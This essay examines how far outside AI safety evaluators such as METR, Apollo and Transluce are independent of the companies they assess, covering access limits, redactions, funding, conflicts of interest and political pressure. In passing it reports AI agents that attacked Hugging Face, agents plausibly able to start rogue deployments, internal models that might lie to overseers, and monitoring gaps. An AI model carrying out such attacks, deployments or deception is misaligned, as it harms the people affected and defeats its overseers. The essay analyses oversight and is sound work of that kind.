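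A company can also choose a demanding scope. METR's assignment covers only one training run, but it is OpenAI's largest so far, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Large reinforcement learning runs are a sensible place to look for misbehaviour, so a clean result there would mean more than one from a minor model.

A company's power to approve an evaluator's staff affects which questions get asked. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce wants to send, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. A company with this power may never need to reject anybody, because an evaluator with only six weeks doesn't have time for a long argument over a nominee. It therefore has a reason to put forward people who will pass easily. Someone who has publicly attacked the company, or who left it on bad terms, looks like a risk to the schedule. The resulting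 team may be just as honest but know less about where to look.

The common rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, required gaps between working for a company and evaluating it, in either order. A gap before the evaluation stops people from judging their own recent work, though it also keeps out those who know the company's weak points best. A gap afterwards does more to prevent softening, because evaluators who hope the company will soon hire them have a reason to please it.

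Employees can tell evaluators about problems that no document describes. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said that employees "help you find your blind spots." NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

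Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring tool was off for two weeks while a model was training. Apollo can look for the logs if its access extends that far. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The person drafting the confirmation will be careful with the wording and might write "monitoring coverage varied during the training period". Apollo would then publish that statement, which is true but less specific than what the engineer said. The engineer may also realize the remark will get back to the company and decide not to make it.

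This rule has some merit. Engineers can be wrong about what happened on another team, and a company can hardly dispute a statement that it has formally confirmed. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That protects readers when Apollo requests an attestation, but not when the conversation that might have led to a request never happens.

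### Control over what the public reads

Redaction typically removes the evidence and leaves the conclusion, so readers may reasonably discount a worrying claim that has little support. The investigators' private report on the Hugging Face attack quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The meaning survived, but readers can dismiss a paraphrase as the investigators' interpretation more easily than they can dismiss the agents' own words.

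Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This ought to protect the findings, but it protects the evidence less, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and nearly all evidence about a problem inside a private system is confidential. An employee checking the draft for trade secrets will also find more of them in ten detailed pages about a serious failure than in a paragraph reporting that a safeguard worked. Bad news therefore tends to lose more of its supporting evidence than good news does, without anyone intending it.

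Companies also influence wording, even when they have no formal right to change it. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report went beyond redactions. In response, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR disclosed this, but without the earlier draft, readers can't tell which edits made the report fairer and which softened it.

Transluce has accepted a stricter limit. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses internally but has not released, and it can't publish results about any such model. If the released models behave well and the internal one lies to its overseers, Transluce's public report will cover only the models that behave well. This is a serious restriction, because companies use their newest models internally first and the public has no other way to learn about them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly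 on an internal research prototype, so a similar rule could have kept much of what happened from the public.

Transluce is free to say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but doing so could violate the ban. If Transluce wrote that its conclusions would have been different without the restriction, readers would guess that the internal model had done worse, and OpenAI might object that this guess was itself a result about an internal-only model. It is unclear from the published terms who would be right.

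Transluce will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits outside management. The committee could then press managers to act on a result that the public never sees. Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and evaluators who appeal to it risk annoying the contact they deal with every day.

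A company can also influence when a report is published. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give software makers this time because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But the report then describes the problem in the past tense, next to the company's account of how it solved it. If the company has released the model in the meantime, the finding also comes too late to affect that decision.

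### The next invitation

The company can also decline to work with the same evaluator again, and it needs no contract term to do this. METR has described the effect of this more frankly than any other evaluator. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot, including the offer of silent exit. It also led METR to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, leave out some unflattering claims that it judged weak and not particularly relevant, and try not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its claims and conclusions, but it thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

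A commenter on METR's online summary attributes the omitted claims to relationships alone, ignoring METR's judgment that the claims were weak. An evaluator might still demand stronger proof for an unflattering claim than for a flattering one without noticing. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, auditors and advisers leaned toward their clients even while trying to be accurate, so METR's confidence in its own judgment, though surely sincere, can't rule out this bias.

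The public probably lost most from the missing comparisons. If one of the four companies watched its agents much less carefully than the others, its customers and regulators would badly want to know, but METR was trying not to draw attention to such contrasts. That choice is defensible, because a ranking based on what each company volunteered could have punished the most open one, and a company that expected to come last might have used its right to leave. The central finding looks less affected, because an evaluator trying to please the companies would be unlikely to conclude, as METR did, that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

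In the Hugging Face report, METR gave another reason for caution. The investigators knew that their work might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Again, METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Even an evaluator that wanted no further access to OpenAI could go easy on the company so that other developers would still bring in outsiders after an embarrassing incident. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not solve this, because the concern is whether any evaluator gets access.

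The same comment under METR's summary continues, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably right in early 2026. By October, Anthropic and other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that has made this pledge would find it awkward to have no evaluators, but it can still replace a difficult one.

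Plans for further work can put pressure on an evaluator even when the company means well. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The pilot should end in mid-January, so Transluce may be writing up its first findings while it negotiates the access it wants for the next assessment. Its staff could worry that unwelcome findings would hurt those negotiations, even if nobody at OpenAI suggests it.

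### Are the restrictions necessary?

Companies have real secrets to protect, and some belong to other people. Customers did not agree to let outsiders read their data, and a company that waives legal privilege for an evaluator might lose it in court. Embedded evaluators could also leak details of an unreleased model or carry them to another company. These risks justify some limits on what evaluators publish and some screening of who gets access.

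OpenAI also argues that embedded evaluation is new. It told NPR that the practice has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". No law required OpenAI to do this, and a cautious first attempt may be better than one that gives more access and leads to a leak.

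The critics mostly accept that secrets need protection, but they object that evaluators with a narrow assignment will find only what the company already knew to ask about. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak has reason to be angry with OpenAI, but few people know more about what outside investigators ask for and what they get.

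Anthropic's programme makes some of OpenAI's limits harder to defend. The two companies compete for the same customers and guard similar secrets, yet Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to their own colleagues. It is too early to say whether this will work without serious leaks, but if it does, security alone can't explain why evaluators at OpenAI need a list of approved people.

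On the other hand, Anthropic removed far more from METR's October assessment than OpenAI appears to have removed from the Hugging Face report, where METR said it had noted in the text every redaction important to its conclusions. When evaluators have wide access but the report is heavily redacted, readers can't check a conclusion, but the evaluators at least reached it with most of the evidence in front of them. Narrow access can make the conclusion itself wrong, possibly without the evaluators knowing. Narrow access is worse because trusting the evaluator gives readers some protection against heavy redaction but none against missing evidence.

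### Publishing what a company refused

Evaluators have begun to report these limits. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Apollo's two reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

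In the Heron example, the evaluators would write that they had asked to run two-day trials and that the developer had refused. Readers would then know that the mild result, 2 break-ins out of 20, came from two-hour attempts and that nobody outside the company had tried anything longer. The developer would also have a reason to agree to the longer trials, since a published refusal looks bad.

This remedy depends on the evaluators knowing what to ask for. If the developer had already run two-day trials secretly, the evaluators could not report a refusal to share the results. They might have learned of the trials from an employee's chance remark or an old Slack message, but OpenAI's pilots restrict those sources. Evaluators might also avoid requests they expect the company to refuse, to save time or to keep relations friendly. The published list of refusals would then be short, and readers could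 easily conclude that the company had been generous with access.

Evaluators can struggle to describe even the gaps they know about. In its October assessment, METR said that some of Anthropic's redactions were difficult to explain clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to omit. A vague description, like a bare disclosure of a conflict of interest, leaves readers unsure how much to discount the findings.

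Announcing an evaluation before it starts makes it harder for a company to withdraw unnoticed. Apollo and Transluce both published outlines of their pilots in November, before they had any findings. If either report fails to appear, journalists and other researchers will know and can ask the evaluator and the company why. A company in METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot could have left without prompting that question.

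Apollo has publicly criticized the limits on its access without waiting for its reports. It had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it took part anyway. By December 4 it was saying that the limits might prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions, as EconoTimes reported. Apollo said this while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of the four months, and OpenAI decides whether to give it more access.

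## Who pays AI evaluators, and what other ties do they have to the companies?

METR takes no money from AI companies, Transluce had done no paid evaluations as of November 2026, and Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models. All three still have ties to the companies, including free use of models, donations from employees, other business and friendships. In almost every case that critics have documented, an evaluator had an opportunity to soften a finding, but nobody has shown that it did so. The best evidence of distorted results comes from capability tests, which have little to do with danger.

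### Donations, fees and free computing

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme based at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. It refuses money from AI companies and gifts made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

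METR does accept free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter the use of their models. Tokens for testing a company's own model don't enrich an evaluator, because it would have no other reason to buy them. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, and if a company cut it off, METR would have to pay for that work or do less of it. The amounts are large for a small nonprofit. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth on one project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the October assessment at Anthropic and used free tokens mostly to analyse data. The free tokens give METR something to lose, but there is no sign that they changed a conclusion.

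Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows more kinds of funding. It reports that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations, and that the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may accept payment for evaluations in future, but would have to disclose it and require the developer to do the same. It also discloses free computing in any report that relied on it, and it refuses funding that comes with editorial control.

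The AI company employees who donated to Transluce gave from their personal holdings. People at AI companies often hold much of their wealth in company shares, so a damaging report could in principle lower the value of those shares and leave donors with less to give. It seems more likely that Transluce's staff would prefer not to embarrass people who support them. But an Anthropic employee who donates to an AI watchdog may well want tough reports, including about Anthropic.

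Transluce is now reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and it received more than five times as much from employees of OpenAI's rival as from OpenAI's own. If the money affects that review, it could make Transluce harsher on OpenAI. The 38% total also leaves out former employees, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave. Somebody who left Anthropic last year with very valuable shares would count as an ordinary donor.

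Other money comes from people who have invested in AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who is also mapping the industry's ties to academia, traced funding and job moves around the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them.

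Some of METR's funding comes from sources tied to Anthropic investors. Its donor list includes Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part in it. These ties are indirect. METR has many donors, and a donor's investment could affect a report only if METR's staff worried that the donor would rather protect the investment than learn about a risk.

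Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some of these investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes the personal profit, but a charity that owns AI shares still has more to give away when they rise. He argues that the structure matters more than anybody's intentions, and asks how the public would feel about a group called "Cleaner Futures" that evaluated oil companies with money from oil investors. His point about public trust is fair, but his map doesn't cover any evaluator's findings, so it can't show whether the money changed them.

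Accenture's tie is more direct, because the company it evaluates pays it. Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The money is meant to build the capacity for such evaluations, not to buy a report. A month later, Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators, which include holding no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially. Accenture can meet the second condition more easily than a small nonprofit could, since it would survive the loss of one client. The people at Faculty who run the evaluation may depend on that client far more than Accenture does, and Moore and colleagues made a similar argument about partners in large accounting firms.

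Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies could reasonably pay most of the cost of evaluating advanced models, since the companies stand to gain the most from them. They also warn that evaluators who need repeat business could become lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors apparently did.

Individual red teamers have less protection than either METR or Accenture. When OpenAI set up a network of outside experts in 2023, it offered to pay them for each project and said many projects would require confidentiality agreements. A specialist who annoys the client loses the fee and may have no public report of the work. If METR annoys a company, it could lose access and free tokens, but the company doesn't pay its staff's salaries.

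### Other business with the same companies

Accenture is also one of Anthropic's customers. Stanciuc reports that it was already running the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when Anthropic chose it as an evaluator. Accenture's consultants also help businesses and governments adopt AI. If Faculty found that Claude often hid its mistakes when writing software, Accenture would have to explain why it had given Claude Code to so many of its staff, and clients might ask why its consultants had recommended it.

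Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how large organisations use AI. That may be true, and heavy users do notice faults that a visiting tester would miss, but they have also committed themselves to the product. Financial auditing had a similar problem when Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress later barred auditors from selling many such services to the listed companies they audit. Accenture's case differs because it also buys from the company it evaluates. This relationship creates an opportunity for influence, but so far nobody has pointed to a finding that it changed.

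A tie to a competitor would push an evaluator toward harsher findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Goodfire had announced the investment publicly. If Anthropic still holds the shares, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from bad news about OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it isn't clear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

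This case therefore shows an opportunity to exaggerate findings more than to soften them. It could still lead indirectly to milder findings, because a company that lets in an evaluator partly owned by its rival has good reason to limit what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator would then find fewer problems.

### Job talks and former employers

Some evaluators care less about their organisation's funding than about their own next job. A skilled evaluator can usually earn much more at an AI company, and the few companies that pay best are the ones being evaluated. People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first post by referring him to AEF-1. He replied on December 3 that AEF-1's checklist covers only whether staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it misses pending job offers, recent employment and finished consulting work. The journal *PNAS*,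 by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman's most serious example comes from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer for simultaneous employment on METR's checklist was "No". That answer was correct, since job talks aren't employment. METR disclosed the talks in its report, in the section Bak-Coleman cites as his source. This matches METR's stated policy of reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing those that remain.

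Disclosure was clearly better than silence, but readers still can't tell how much to discount the assessment. Anthropic's redactions make this worse, because readers have to rely more on the people who saw the evidence. METR could have taken the person off the project once the talks began. That would have been hard on a small team, since Bot Mutiny estimates that the whole effort took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks.

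METR's assessment doesn't look softened, at least in its main number. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, and an evaluator that wanted a calmer headline could have led with that figure. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which is not reassuring because AI's risks may grow as it speeds up its own development.

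It is also unclear which number a job candidate hoping to please Anthropic would have favored. Slower progress sounds safer, but Bak-Coleman describes the work as an assessment before Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and investors might be pleased to hear that progress had doubled. The judgments about risk offered a clearer way to please the company, and the evidence for those is mostly missing. There was a serious opportunity to soften the findings in this case, but there is no evidence that this happened.

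Bak-Coleman also gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on whether AI could be dangerously persuasive. OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its published safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. Former consultants may hope for more work, or not want to find that the document they contributed to missed something. The second concern applies only weakly to Hewitt, because his work for OpenAI was about persuasion, not mental health.

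Transluce automatically removes people from an evaluation if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it. Past consulting doesn't trigger automatic removal. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce can then remove them or have somebody check their work more closely. Its rules would therefore allow Hewitt to take part, provided that Transluce considered the earlier consulting. Bak-Coleman lists the connection but doesn't identify anything in the mental health report that is milder than the evidence supports, so the connection again shows only an opportunity to soften findings.

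Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited with work on evaluations and infrastructure in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman found no mention of his earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Cunningham had written about the move on his own website, but METR could have disclosed it in one line, and readers shouldn't have to search the personal pages of everyone who worked on a report.

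Former employees may be biased for or against a company. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after concluding that it had become hard to publish good research there. People who leave unhappily may judge a company more severely than strangers would. Others still have friends there, own shares or hope to return. A useful disclosure would therefore include when the person left and whether they still hold shares. The report's main finding about rogue deployments is unflattering, so it doesn't suggest that Cunningham or anyone else was protecting a former employer.

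The two people Bak-Coleman names in his first post are weaker examples. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and his biography on Guidelight's website says so. He seems unlikely to favour OpenAI's management, since in 2025 he helped organise an open letter against its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was once a founding adviser to Transluce, which is another evaluator and not an AI company. That tie would matter if Transluce had to check METR's work, because a second opinion is worth less when the two organisations share people.

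METR's conflict policy contains a stricter test than the checklist. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should write down every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. Many readers probably would if an evaluator were discussing a job with the company under assessment. A job there that ended months earlier might pass the test, if METR disclosed it. But METR applies the test to itself, and the research on auditors suggests that people are poor judges of their own bias.

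### Friends and relatives

METR wrote in one of its reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) praises METR for disclosing this but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to accountants' legal standard of independence. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

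Friendship could lead an evaluator to soften a finding even when money plays no part. It is unpleasant to write that a friend has been careless, and easy to accept their explanation. But the people who know how frontier models work mostly come from the same few companies and research groups, so excluding everyone with friends in the industry would leave very few qualified evaluators. Friends inside a company may also tell an evaluator about problems that an outsider would never hear about. METR's disclosure shows that these ties exist, but Gyges gives no example of a finding that they changed.

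Transluce owns no shares in AI developers, and it automatically excludes evaluators who hold a significant financial interest, either directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. The automatic rule doesn't cover siblings. If a tester's sister owned a million dollars of shares in the developer of the model being tested, the tester should still report them as a potential conflict, and Transluce would have to decide what to do. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for a similar gap, using a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before assessing the company they both founded.

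### When ties affected a capability test

In two well-known cases from 2025, a testing organisation's ties to AI companies affected what it disclosed or measured. Both involved tests of how well models perform tasks, so the companies wanted high scores, whereas they would usually prefer low scores in a test for danger.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, released in November 2024. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved roughly 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this access. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing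 the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch arranged to withhold some solutions as a check. When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The drop from OpenAI's December result may have an innocent explanation. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested.

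OpenAI's funding changed what Epoch told the public and when. It gave OpenAI an opportunity to inflate its score, but there is no proof that OpenAI did so. Epoch itself published the lower result, although OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The main lesson for safety evaluators is that if they agree by contract to keep their funding secret, a conflict policy that requires disclosure can't help readers until the secrecy ends.

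The other case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies like to advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let some companies test many versions of a model in private and then publish the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions leading up to the release of Llama 4.

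This raises scores even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

Companies also received very different amounts of data from the site. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30%. In one experiment, training a model on more of this data roughly doubled its success rate on a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had become better at pleasing the site's users, but had not necessarily improved at other tasks.

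LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of this. It said that its policy on private testing was public, that any developer could submit models, and that one company's choice to submit more than another did not amount to unfair treatment. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had an interest in the result because its own models are on the leaderboard. Still, Meta's conduct supports the central complaint. Meta advertised a high ranking for a version of Llama 4 it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released ranked far lower.

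This is the only case here with good evidence that an arrangement between a tester and the companies changed published results. It doesn't show that money was the reason. The site needed access to the companies' models to remain interesting, and it was still becoming a business when the study came out, so dependence on access explains the change at least as well as payment does.

The same selection could happen in safety testing even if no evaluator softened its findings. If Heron's developer hired five teams confidentially and allowed only the one with the mildest report to publish, that report could still be honest. Readers would need to know about the other four reports to recognize the selection.

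## Does public or political hostility make evaluators more cautious?

Evaluators who report danger can expect some people to call them alarmists, and a company that admits its models misbehaved can expect an angry response. Either reaction could encourage milder reports, as could pressure on government testers, whose superiors decide what they publish. The evidence that any of this has changed a finding is mostly anecdotal, and it is stronger for reports that were never published than for reports that were toned down. Public anger has also helped evaluators by pushing companies to give them access.

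### Attacks on evaluators as alarmists

Many of the attacks in 2026 targeted effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good for the most people. Many members fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and some work at AI companies for that reason. In September the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its undersecretaries, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit worries about AI before those worries lead to laws.

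Other critics attacked METR by name. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety groups to what it calls the censorship industry, and criticizes METR's chief executive for supporting open borders. It also argues that safety groups gain power from the alarming incidents they interpret. Bass (2026), in a post on X, called for a congressional investigation and alleged that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic because METR's funders depend on Anthropic's shares. Views on immigration don't affect whether a test result is correct. The complaint about money is more relevant, but Bass goes much too far in claiming that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, since METR refuses money from AI companies.

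Some of the scorn comes from academics. Bak-Coleman, who mapped the evaluators' funding, calls claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank". METR exists to study whether developers could lose control of their systems, so its subject alone can attract that label.

Evaluators who fear ridicule could soften a finding by cutting the sentences that explain why it matters. Suppose the team that tested Heron, the invented model, drafts a summary saying that it broke into the copy of the hospital's network on 11 of 20 tries and that a similar attack on a real hospital could kill patients. Hostile readers would quote the warning about deaths as proof of ideology, so the team might cut it and keep only the number. That would make the report milder than it should be if the team had good evidence for the warning, but would improve the report if the warning was speculation.

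METR has said it made cautious choices about claims and comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report, but it attributed them to its relationships with companies. Evaluators who soften a sentence to avoid ridicule have little reason to say so, which makes the effect of hostility hard to measure.

The hostility has had a clearer effect on whom officials trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for ties to those companies and to effective altruism. For example, one lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended.

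The alternatives Curi describes include businesses that already evaluate AI for clients, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen. Its head of AI told her that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. The criticism may be fair, though Booz Allen would gain from winning the work. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models.

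AI companies have mostly kept choosing the groups under attack. Anthropic also turned to Accenture, a conventional consultancy, but within two months of Curi's article, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give METR access. The attacks seem to have somewhat reduced Washington's trust in evaluators, but not the evaluators' access to models.

### Subpoenas for OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Elon Musk was suing to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the other opposition. The nonprofits were mostly campaigners and watchdogs, not organisations that test models, but small evaluators could face the same costs.

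One recipient was the Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee, Tyler Johnston, and income of less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI asked the group for all its funding sources and for its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that this material included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Lawyers told Johnston he didn't have to hand over everything. When he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute.

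Another recipient was Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff. The group had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law, and OpenAI asked for the group's communications about it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors, and that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. Kwon later said that the other nonprofits had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. These reasons explain the questions about Musk's money, but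 are much less convincing as reasons to demand messages about a safety law. In August 2025, after seeing the scope of OpenAI's requests, the court said it was reconsidering how much the company could ask for.

An evaluator has similar confidential material, including notes of conversations with a company's employees. If employees think the company's lawyers could obtain those notes, they may say less, and the evaluator's report will be milder because there is less evidence. A small evaluator might also leave out a harsh but defensible sentence because it couldn't afford to defend it in court.

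The subpoenas did not silence these two nonprofits. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not responded. He and Johnston both spoke publicly about their experiences, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great." Calvin waited to speak until the governor had signed SB 53, which he said was to keep attention on the bill's merits. Reporters hear most from people who are willing to talk, so these cases can't show how many other groups became more cautious.

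### Pressure on government testers

Government testers don't depend on company fees, but their superiors can hold back a report, replace a director or move the office. Staff who expect this may avoid submitting a report they think will cause trouble.

*Wired* described a possible example in August 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, had helped organise a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia in October 2024. Participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. NIST had a report on the exercise around the end of Joe Biden's presidency but did not publish it.

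People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. That fear would have been realistic, since the new administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation from NIST's guide to AI risk. But a former insider said publishing had already become very difficult under Biden, which suggests a slower and more general problem. The participants had also found parts of NIST's guide too vague to use, so embarrassment could have played a role. The political explanation is plausible, but it depends on anonymous accounts, and nobody has produced an order to suppress the report.

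Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in June 2026 officials told NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was supposed to last while the administration implemented a new executive order, which invited companies to let the government examine their models up to 30 days before release. Officials were also increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

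Security is a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it doesn't easily justify withholding every report, including any showing that a model is weak. But officials who wanted only to hide bad news would not have needed to withhold good news too. The public lost access to all the results, while the centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government, so officials could still act on a warning.

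The centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but replaced him before he had fully joined. The Daily Signal quotes the department praising the scientific leadership of his successor, Chris Fall, who resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. An official there blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department.

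By November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News, some critics worried that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

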